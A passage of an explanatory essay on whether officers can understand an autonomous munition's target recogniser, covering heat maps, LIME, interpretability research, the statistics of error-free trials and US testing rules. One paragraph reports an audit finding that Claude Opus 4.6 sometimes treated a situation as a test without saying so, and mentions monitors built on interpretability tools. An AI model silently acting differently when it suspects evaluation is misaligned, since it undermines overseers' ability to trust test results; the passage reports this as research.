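The munition dives without anyone's approval, so nobody can look at an explanation of the target's label before the explosion. Before launch, engineers can explain the labels that the network gives to test images or pictures from a reconnaissance drone. After a strike, investigators can use the manufacturer's copy of the frozen network to explain the fatal label, but they also need the image that the munition's camera recorded. The explosion has probably destroyed that image unless the munition transmitted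 it.

### How the methods work

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a label. For the invented recogniser with two weights, one for the turret and one for the dark ground, an engineer can measure how much the score changes with each input. The results are 10 and 0 for the version that uses the turret, and 0 and 10 for the version that uses the ground. This tells the two versions apart, although they did equally well on every test image. For a real network, a computer works backwards through the layers to calculate how much the score for "tank" would change if each of the 327,680 points became slightly brighter, then colours the points with the largest effect. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, does this for the patterns in a late layer and produces a coarser map.

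Each heat map concerns one label for one image. Engineers can generate thousands before a launch and look for recurring patterns, but any general conclusion is their own inference.

Another approach replaces the network with a simpler model that behaves like it for a single image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME.

1. Software divides the image into regions of similar points.
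2. It makes many copies, greys out a random selection of regions in each, and runs the network on all of them.
3. It fits a short formula to the results, with a number for each of the most important regions. Copies that resemble the original count for more.

Suppose the munition's network labels a tractor as a tank, and the image has only two regions, the vehicle and the ground.

| What the network receives | Confidence in "tank" |
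|---|---|
| Vehicle and ground | 0.94 |
| Ground only | 0.80 |
| Vehicle only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

If all four copies count equally, the formula that fits best is 0.09, plus 0.12 if the vehicle is visible, plus 0.72 if the ground is visible. The ground therefore contributes six times as much as the vehicle. The formula holds only for this image and close variations of it, so a different tractor would require a new formula. Ribeiro and colleagues also devised a way to choose a small, varied set of explained cases from which people could judge a model as a whole, but in 2016 they had not worked out how to do this for images.

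Explanations by example show the training images that the network treats as most similar to a new image. Software compares the numbers that a late layer produces for each image and retrieves the closest matches. If a tractor's closest matches are five tanks on wet grass, an engineer may suspect the grass, but cannot tell from the pictures whether the network matched them by grass or by shape. A large distance between a combine harvester and its nearest match can warn the engineer that the training images contained nothing like it. The warning fails if the layer produces similar numbers for harvesters and tanks, because the distance is then small.

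The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and instead use models they can read. People can study a readable model before using it, and what they read covers every decision it could make. Radar researchers have tried to build one. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes a recogniser that converts a network's features into scattering centres, the parts of a vehicle that reflect radar strongly. It multiplies the strength of each centre by a weight and adds up the results to get the label. The design reportedly keeps its accuracy. An engineer can check the addition and ask whether the centres belong to a real tank. But a trained network still extracts the centres, so that step remains hard to read.

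Finally, researchers can study the inside of an ordinary network. They find out what makes each neuron (a single unit in a layer) respond, follow its connections to other neurons, and switch neurons off to see how the output changes. A group of connected neurons that does a recognisable job is called a circuit. If this method worked on the munition's recogniser, engineers would know its general rule before launch, as the strong reading requires.

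### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. They chose 20 training photographs that would teach it this cue, and it then sorted 60 more by whether they had snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning then saw the program's answers for ten photographs. Eight were right, but the program had called one husky on snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the program and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

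| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the program | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is the best evidence in favour of explanation methods, because the explanations revealed the cue and lowered people's undeserved trust in the program. But the experiment was small and had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Nearly half the students had already guessed from the program's mistakes that snow was the cue. The experiment also tested only a bad program, so it does not show whether explanations would have left people's trust in a good one intact.

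Another of their experiments partly answers that last doubt. Two programs sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first was right 94.0 per cent of the time on test messages, but it relied on incidental features of the collection, such as the word "Posting" in the message headers. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6 per cent. On new web pages, the first scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0 per cent, so a buyer who went by the test scores would have picked the worse program. People without expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both and were good at picking the one that did better on the new pages.

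Shaya describes a parallel military case from radar. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on a network that recognised 97.6 per cent of the MSTAR vehicles, and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten types. This agrees with the experiments in which researchers removed or replaced the background. But Schumacher and colleagues had warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were relying on clutter shared by the training and test images, so researchers already knew to check for it.

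The heat maps also could not show how much harm the clutter would do in other scenes. Shaya measured this with ATRNet-STAR by training a network on backgrounds alone. The network identified 75.6 per cent of the missing vehicles in scenes like those it had trained on, and 6.9 per cent in new scenes.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

A convincing heat map may have little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, throughout the network or layer by layer, and redrawing the map. Random weights contain nothing that the network learned, so a map that reflects learning should change. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

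Some maps barely changed. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. Plain Grad-CAM, which Heiligers and Huizing used, passed. The maps that failed looked like drawings of the edges in the picture. A neatly outlined tank would probably reassure an officer, even though an untrained network could have produced much the same outline.

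One weakness of the check is that its result depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. In these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map differed from that of a random network. A method that fails the original check may therefore still be useful for some purposes. For example, a map could help engineers tell whether a network relies on a vehicle or the grass around it, because the two are in different places. It would help less with another cue that Li and colleagues found in MSTAR, the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground, because it could highlight both regions without showing that the network compares them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in LIME, which cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs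 as "retro", because the tint is not specific to any region.

The problem extends beyond heat maps. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of brain activity because they had not corrected their statistics for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanation methods have the same weakness. Several kinds, including some that study a network's internal features, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper calls on researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against other possible explanations.

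Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of an image the network relied on. Wood recounts an example from Rudin in which two heat maps of the same animal are nearly identical, though one shows the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute. A soldier who saw only the husky map would think it was a good reason to believe the label.

### Different networks, same explanation

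Better heat maps would not remove every difficulty. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods, those whose scores are complete and linear, cannot answer some simple questions about a network. Scores are complete if they add up, over all the features, to the difference between the network's output and a baseline output. They are linear if a network whose output is the sum of two others' outputs also has scores that are the sums of theirs. The Shapley values that Li and colleagues used to measure the contribution of clutter have both properties.

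An invented example with a single feature, the brightness of the ground, shows the problem. In the image, the brightness is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two networks both give "tank" a score of 3 at this brightness and a score of 0 at the baseline, where the ground is black. Since there is only one feature, its contribution must be 3 − 0 = 3 for both networks. The networks could still behave in opposite ways:

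- In network P, the score rises steadily, so at a brightness of 0.6 it is 3.6.
- In network Q, the score climbs to 5 at a brightness of 0.4 and then falls by 2 for every further 0.1, so at 0.6 it is 1.

An officer cannot learn from the score of 3 whether slightly brighter ground would make the mistake more likely. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a rich enough class of models, anyone using only such scores to answer questions like this can do no better than guess.

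Heat maps may still be useful despite the theorem, which concerns what the scores guarantee across all the networks that might have produced them. Real recognisers may behave more regularly than network Q. Engineers can also settle the question directly by brightening the ground in the image and running the network again, but this is a test of behaviour that they could have done without the explanation.

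*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a problem that arises even in much simpler networks when features matter only in combination. Suppose a network adds 4 to the score for "tank" if it detects both a turret and a gun barrel, and nothing if it detects only one. Giving each feature a score of 2 wrongly suggests that a turret alone would add 2. Giving either of them 4 or 0 is no better. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead, so the turret and barrel together receive 4. This solves the problem for engineers who know which features belong together, or who build a network that learns the groups.

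### Finding a fault that nobody expects

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a fault and checking whether people find it. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated such a test by adding ten useless features that seemed to predict the label in the training data but not in the final test. They then trained pairs of models whose accuracy appeared to differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, although one was at least 5 points worse in the final test. A simulated user rejected predictions that relied on the planted features and used those rejections to choose between the models. It chose the better model more often with LIME's explanations than with those of rival methods.

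The simulated user recognised every planted feature as soon as it appeared in an explanation. Real engineers have to notice that something is wrong, which is easy with snow under a husky but much harder with soil moisture in a radar image, or with the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, which make no sense to people even when they can see where the patterns are in the image. Explanation methods therefore work best on faults that people already half suspect, but meeting the understanding requirement also means finding the faults that nobody suspects.

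Experiments with people give mixed results. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found that the benefit of heat maps and similar methods varied widely from task to task. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites studies in which people performed better when a system displayed its uncertainty, including when they had to take over from it. But Puscas warns that explanations can reinforce people's wrong ideas about a system, overwhelm them with detail, or persuade them when they should check further. Most of the visual tools make sense only to experts in machine learning.

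Puscas gives the example of a screen that shows an 87 per cent probability that an object is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether 87 per cent is enough and what the other 13 per cent means. The munition applies a threshold instead, with no operator, so the people who might misplace their trust are those who approve the weapon. They may see explanations for a handful of images in which the network responded to turrets, and conclude that it always does.

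### Reading the inside of the network

Because of these problems, many researchers hoped to work out a network's mechanism itself. The largest efforts have recently become less ambitious. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar change at the AI company Anthropic. The team there had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into readable components, but a complete account proved difficult to obtain, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

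Meanwhile, partial tools have proved useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its answers, and the researchers confirmed this with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

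This tool would be hard to transfer to the munition. Both of its models start as copies of the language model under study, which can already write, whereas a small network that labels tanks cannot.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that networks are so hard to read, with evidence from image networks, which are closer to a target recogniser. The best-known evidence that unrelated features share neurons was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire and helped to establish the view that features share neurons, now attributes such findings to poor tools and flaws in the design of early networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early network, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to its design, with the same size and training data.

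Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer some support from language models. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also show that a description of what activates a neuron can mislead readers about what it does to the output. One neuron helped a model produce the name "John", both for the author of a Gospel and for a password-cracking tool, but an automated description of what activated it did not mention John.

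If Cammarata is right, manufacturers could design recognisers so that engineers can name nearly every neuron. That would be a large step towards the strong reading, but naming neurons is easier than predicting errors. Cammarata found that smaller networks use broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. A small recogniser might have a neuron for large vehicles with something long sticking out at the front. Engineers who had seen it respond only to tanks would name it "tank", and would be surprised when it responded to the combine harvester. They could test their understanding by using their account of the neurons to predict the network's mistakes on new images, then running the network on those images. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and reports no such test on a target recogniser.

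### Should the law require explanations?

Article 36, the organisation that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", wants the law to require weapons that people can explain. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that opacity makes it harder to predict what a weapon will do and to hold anyone accountable. A legal requirement would rule out some kinds of system, give officials a standard for reviewing weapons under development, and help courts judge how soldiers used permitted weapons. Civilian rules on automated decisions already include duties to make decisions explainable, covering both how systems are designed and what organisations owe people harmed by the decisions.

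In *Algorithmic fog of war*, the legal scholars Kwik and Van Engers (2021) reach a similar conclusion from existing law. The laws of war do not mention opaque AI, but many of the duties they impose depend on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do and explain what it did. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that states cannot meet these duties with a system that offers no interpretability. They ask states to build in interpretability during development, but they do not demand complete transparency. They want states to balance transparency against performance, which they admit is difficult.

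Wood thinks these hopes are too high. Explanations help designers during development and investigators after a mistake, but for a weapon that operates without supervision they have "zero value during deployments". Wood also thinks an officer can make little use of them before the launch, because the weapon's choice may depend on the angle, the temperature, the light and much else. A list of everything that might matter would be too long to use, and a shorter list might omit the factor that causes the mistake.

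Explanations might even make matters worse. Officials could treat explainability as a formality, and commanders might assume that anyone can use an explainable weapon without knowing it well. Puscas adds that if a system seemed fully explainable, people might blame its operator entirely for its errors, which could be more blame than the operator deserves.

Wood's argument about the list is convincing if the officer wants to know how the network will label each object in each possible condition. It is weaker against general findings, such as "This recogniser relies on the grass around the vehicle." That finding is short, and an officer who hears it can ask whether the grass here resembles the grass in the training images. Designers and fault-finders can pass such findings on, so explanations can help an officer who never looks at a heat map. The officer then learns of a failure mode and the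 conditions in which to expect it, which is the content of the middle reading.

The two sides also have different moments in mind. As Wood argues, officers would have less need of explanations before the launch if testing let them predict a weapon's behaviour well enough. The farmer's family would still want to know why the munition hit his tractor, and Article 36's proposal would still serve them. But half (a) concerns what people understood or could have understood by the launch, and an explanation that investigators find afterwards cannot add to what the officer knew then.

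### Who could understand what

None of the methods measures how often the recogniser errs, so satisfying the weak reading requires tests. For the other readings, an explanation's value depends on who receives it.

| Method | What it could contribute | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps and local formulas | Suspected failure modes to test, for the middle reading | Engineers and testers |
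| Similar training examples | Some warning that a vehicle is unlike those in the training images, for the middle reading | Testers, or a commander's staff with pictures of the area |
| Readable models | Part of the strong reading, as far as people can read the model | Engineers, who could teach officers the main rules |
| Internal features and circuits | The strong reading, if researchers can use them to predict new mistakes | Specialists |

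The methods also change what counts as an excuse for people who never tried to understand the weapon. Shaya's checks on the role of the background need only two extra training runs, and an engineer can easily draw heat maps for a whole test collection. If investigators use such methods to discover that the munition struck the tractor because of the ground beneath it, the manufacturer cannot plead that the network was a black box, because its engineers could have discovered this before anyone launched the weapon. They would have a better excuse if no available method could have revealed the cue.

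## How much can testing tell the people who must answer for the weapon?

Explanation methods can lead engineers to suspect that the recogniser relies on the grass around a vehicle, but only trials can show how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. In a trial, testers show the recogniser a civilian vehicle and record whether it labels the vehicle a tank with enough confidence to trigger a dive. A series of trials can support a claim of the form "in conditions like these, the false alarm rate is below this figure". The figure depends mainly on the number of trials, but it is much harder to decide which conditions count as "like these".

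### What a run without errors shows

Suppose the recogniser is tested on 149 civilian vehicles and mistakes none of them for a target. Its false alarm rate could still be above zero, because it may have passed by chance. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 2 per cent, the chance of no errors in 149 trials is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. A recogniser with a rate of 2 per cent or more would therefore pass this test less than one time in 20, so statisticians say the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent.

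To find the limit for any number of error-free trials, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, so ten times as many trials support a limit about ten times lower. The last column of the table shows what each limit means for a launch over the farmland, where forty civilian vehicles pass. It assumes, as before, that no tank appears first and that errors are independent.

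| Error-free trials | False alarm rate is below | Chance of diving on a civilian vehicle is below |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 2% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | 33% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

A munition with a flawless record over 149 trials could still be more likely than not to attack a civilian vehicle. The 55 per cent is a worst case, though. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for a best guess. If we start with no idea how reliable a program is, and it runs for *t* hours without failing, we should put the chance that it survives another *s* hours at *t*/(*t* + *s*). Counting vehicles instead of hours, the chance of getting past forty more without an error is 149/189, or 79 per cent, which leaves a 21 per cent chance of a wrong attack.

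A recogniser can meet a single limit for all civilian vehicles and still fail often in particular cases, such as buses at dusk. Testers might therefore want a separate 2 per cent limit for each combination of four kinds of weather, five backgrounds and six types of vehicle. At 149 trials per combination, the 120 combinations would require 17,880 trials.

Even a very good recogniser would probably make a mistake in these trials. With a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would make about 18 errors, and about 17 of the 120 combinations would contain at least one. The testers could allow one error per combination, but would then need 236 trials in each to support the same limit. They could also approve the weapon only for the combinations without errors, but some of those may have passed by luck. If the true error rate were 2 per cent in every combination, about six of the 120 would still pass.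 Keeping the chance of any of them passing below 5 per cent would take 386 trials per combination, or 46,320 in all.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of trials by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. Thirty well-chosen combinations include every pairing of weather, background and vehicle type, which brings the total down to 4,470. However, testers could then miss an error that occurs only with buses on ploughed land in rain.

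Real conditions vary in far more than three ways. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists humidity, sun angle, snow, wildlife and many other conditions, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of them.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but 149 images of ten tractors, taken in one field on one afternoon, are not. A network that classifies a tractor correctly from one angle will probably do so from a slightly different one. At worst, the images count as only ten trials, and ten trials without an error show only that the error rate is below 26 per cent. Errors also cluster in war, for example when the network misidentifies buses at dusk.

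The test conditions must also resemble those in which the army will use the weapon. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of operational use, and stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. An army can't draw a random sample of conditions from a war that hasn't started. The limit no longer holds if shifted conditions are more common in the war than they were in the trials, or if the enemy chooses what the munition's sensors pick up.

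Finally, the calculation assumes that the system stays the same. The munition's frozen weights help, but Project Maven's contractors sometimes retrained its software overnight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the repair can make a program. If engineers retrain a recogniser to stop it mistaking buses for tanks, they may also change how it labels lorries, so the testers have to start counting again.

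Test results may not fully apply once the network moves to different hardware. Engineers often compress a network to fit a small computer, so the one in the munition may differ slightly from the one that passed in the laboratory. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to consider the effects.

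### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Engineers faced the same arithmetic with flight software long before neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system meant to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

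Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem, because the faults that appear most often tend to be repaired first, and each later one takes longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

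Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to observe around 96 deaths.

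These results are less discouraging for the munition, since nobody expects it to err only once in a billion vehicles. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a system that receives ten inputs a second would take 1.14 million years, but testing one that receives an input once a month would take only 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubt that the exception helps with real-time systems such as flight controls.

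The recogniser is closer to the exception. It receives about forty inputs in its working life, if each vehicle counts as one, and a laboratory computer can run it on stored images far faster than vehicles cross a field. The testers will run out of independent, correctly labelled images from the right conditions long before they run out of computer time. Measuring a 2 per cent error rate to within 20 per cent would still take about 4,800 trials, because the testers would again need to see about 96 errors. That is feasible for a few important conditions but very expensive for 120. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's defence laboratory, takes a similar view of software in general. It concludes that engineers can put a number on software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

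### Evidence besides trials

Testers usually know something about a weapon before they start. For example, the manufacturer may have already built five good recognisers by the same method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes that is 86 per cent, which leaves a one in seven chance of a bad recogniser. The calculation also assumes that the new recogniser is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

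An expert who has studied the design may be more confident than that. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important, because people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. But the expert's remaining doubt can matter more than the claim. Suppose an expert is 95 per cent sure that the recogniser mistakes fewer than 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, and has no idea what the rate is otherwise. At worst, if the expert is wrong, the recogniser mistakes every civilian vehicle for a target. The expert should then allow for a chance of up to 5.1 per cent that it mislabels the next one, and nearly all of that comes from the doubt.

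An army could also require two separately developed networks to agree before the munition dives. If each mistook 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 0.04 per cent of those vehicles. Experiments with ordinary software found a much smaller benefit, because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Neural networks probably have the same problem, since models that fail the same visual puzzle mostly fail for the same reason.

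Simulation offers a cheaper way to cover many conditions. Engineers can generate a million images of buses in every kind of light, but the results apply to the real sensor only if the simulated images resemble real ones in the ways that matter to the network. Testers can check this by photographing real vehicles, simulating the same scenes and comparing the labels. The real false alarm rate cannot be higher than

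simulated false alarm rate + share of scenes where the two labels differ

Suppose the testers compare the recogniser's labels for real and simulated images of 299 scenes, and the labels always agree. By the earlier formula, they can be 95 per cent confident that the labels differ in less than 1 per cent of scenes. Even if the recogniser then makes no errors in a million simulated trials, they can claim only that its error rate with the real camera is below about 1 per cent. To claim 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 comparisons with real images, as many as they would need without the simulation. The simulation helps only if they have good reason to think it is equally faithful in all conditions, because comparisons from one condition then count towards the others.

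Simulators may not be so faithful. Woo and Lee's computer tests failed to identify the printed patterns that generally worked best outdoors. The Department of Defense guidebook warns of a "reality gap" between simulated and real conditions. It advises testers to check simulations against physical tests and to use simulation alongside live testing, not in place of it.

Good models of enemy equipment are also scarce. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the latest annual report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), says that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models available for operational tests.

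If a bridge holds a 60-tonne lorry in a stress test, engineers can be confident that it will hold a 40-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks any such scale of difficulty, so they regard stress tests mainly as a way of finding faults. A recogniser that works in thick fog may fail in thin fog if the thin fog produces a pattern that it associates with tanks.

Testers can also search deliberately for failures. The guidebook describes software that explores a simulation for conditions in which a system's output changes sharply, so that testers can try those conditions in the field. People can also search for failures without a simulator. In one case from the guidebook, experts examined a plan to fly an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the required safety reviews had been done. They asked how each command from the network or its operators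 could become dangerous, found 50 more safety-critical problems, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

Testers can find failure modes by searching for them, but they can't calculate an error rate from the search, because they chose cases in which they expected trouble. If they find that the recogniser has a problem with buses at dusk, for example, they can then show it a random selection of buses at dusk and count its errors. This is probably the most practical way to get the error rates that the middle reading of half (a) requires.

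### Is a good record enough without an explanation?

Some philosophers think that a good enough record justifies relying on an opaque system. In 2019 Alex John London defended this view for AI in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although researchers still dispute how it works. They can justify these prescriptions with trials. Plausible theories about the body have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that properly tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation, and that regulators should restrict a system to the tasks it has been tested for.

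In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a more general version for computer simulations, called "computational reliabilism". Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Durán and Formanek assess a simulation's reliability by checking the program against its specification and the world, testing whether its results survive small changes to its assumptions, and considering its past successes and failures and the judgement of experts.

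A reliabilist could answer Devitt's worry about the soldier who is right only by luck. That soldier's method of identifying civilians is generally unreliable, so one success proves little. An officer who relies on a recogniser with a very low error rate is in a better position, even if nobody can explain any of its labels.

The difficulty is that a process is reliable only relative to a class of situations. Recogniser B, from the earlier example, gave false alarms only on buses at dusk. Suppose that testers took 2,000 of its 10,000 test images at dusk. B then has three error rates for the next bus that appears at dusk:

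| Class of situations | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
| Civilian vehicles at dusk | 100 of 2,000 | 5% |
| Buses at dusk | 100 of 200 | 50% |

All three rates are correct. Philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem. The officer can't simply use the narrowest class, because they could narrow it further, to red buses at dusk on wet grass, until it contained only the bus in front of the camera, which nobody has tested. They should stop when further differences no longer affect the network, but it seems nobody can tell when that is unless someone understands what the network responds to.

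Medicine has the same problem, but doctors know more about what makes patients different. They know roughly how the body absorbs and gets rid of drugs, so they hesitate to apply a trial's results to pregnant women or people with kidney failure if the trial didn't include them. This knowledge helps them decide which patients the results apply to, even when they don't know how the drug works.

One reply is that testers can find the important differences in the results, without looking inside the network. If they sort B's 10,000 labels by vehicle type and hour, the buses stand out. This works for any condition that the testers recorded and that varied during the trials. It would not reveal a problem with damp soil if every trial took place in a dry week. Testers who sort the results in hundreds of ways will also find some groups that look bad by chance, so they need fresh trials to check them.

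The objection is therefore only partly right. Officers can rely on a recogniser without knowing its mechanism, but somebody needs evidence about which differences affect its output. Explanation methods can supply some of that evidence. When radar researchers found that networks were using the clutter around a vehicle, testers had a reason to vary the ground and record it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no software system can be dependable under all conditions, so its developers must state explicitly what they claim for it.

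### What American testers have to measure

The 2024 Department of Defense manual requires test plans for AI-enabled weapons to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. The manual lets each programme set its own required scores.

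The commander needs the false alarm rate to estimate the danger to civilians, but it is not one of these three measures. Precision comes closest, but it depends on how common tanks are. In the earlier calculation, precision fell from 98 to 32 per cent when tanks became rare, although the false alarm rate stayed the same. The manual tells programmes to add measures that suit the mission, so testers can also report the false alarm rate. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correspond directly to how a system performs in operations.

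Other requirements in the manual deal with the assumptions behind the calculation. Testers must withhold some images from the developers so that nobody can tune the network to them. These images must include examples unlike the training data. Test organisations must also define what makes a test adequate, for example by measuring how closely the test images match the environment where the weapon will operate. They must plan to detect later changes in the data the weapon receives.

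The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what a system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should work. For the munition, testers could describe situations to officers, ask them to predict the false alarm rate in each, and compare their answers with trial results. This would directly test whether an officer satisfies the middle reading. The manual also covers how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, but that ability offers little protection when nobody supervises the munition after launch.

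These requirements call for skilled people, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from DOT&E, the office that independently oversees operational tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

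The cuts leave fewer independent experts to check whether 149 images came from 149 vehicles or from ten, though they do not necessarily mean fewer trials, because the military services run the operational tests themselves. DOT&E also reports that the Pentagon needs more expertise in software and data analysis to quantify the risks of AI-enabled systems, and calls for investment in realistic simulated test ranges for autonomous ones. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, argues that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI, and recommends spending more on test environments and on teams that try to make systems fail.

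### What the commander can truthfully claim

Imagine that the testing went well, and that the commander plans to launch the munition on a rainy day over ploughed land where the only civilian traffic is tractors. With a good test report, the commander could say:

"Testers showed this version of the recogniser 149 different tractors on ploughed land in rain, each chosen independently of the others. It mistook none of them for a tank. A recogniser that made this mistake at least 2 per cent of the time would pass such a test less than one time in 20."

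This is enough for the weak reading of half (a) and for part of the middle one. The commander still has to combine it with the expected traffic. If forty tractors will cross the area in the next half hour, the trials cannot rule out a 55 per cent chance of hitting at least one. A commander who launches anyway knowingly accepts that risk and can answer for it if a farmer is killed.

The commander could not conclude from the same report that the munition is safe around tractors, or that it is 98 per cent certain to be right when it dives. The report gives no limit for a combine harvester, or for a tractor the enemy has disguised. It also does not show whether today's rain and soil are like those in the trials in every way that affects the network's output.

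## Can strict limits on use make an opaque recogniser understandable enough?

The commander's test report covers tractors on ploughed land in rain. One way to handle its gaps is to launch the munition only in rain, over ploughed land where tractors are the only civilian vehicles. Nobody then needs to know what the network would do in snow, because the munition won't be used there. A competence envelope is the stated set of conditions in which testers have shown a system to work, and outside which nobody may use it. If people could keep the munition inside one, an officer might satisfy the middle reading of half (a) without anyone examining the network's internal workings, since there would be only a few conditions to know about.

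### Boxing in a machine that nobody can read

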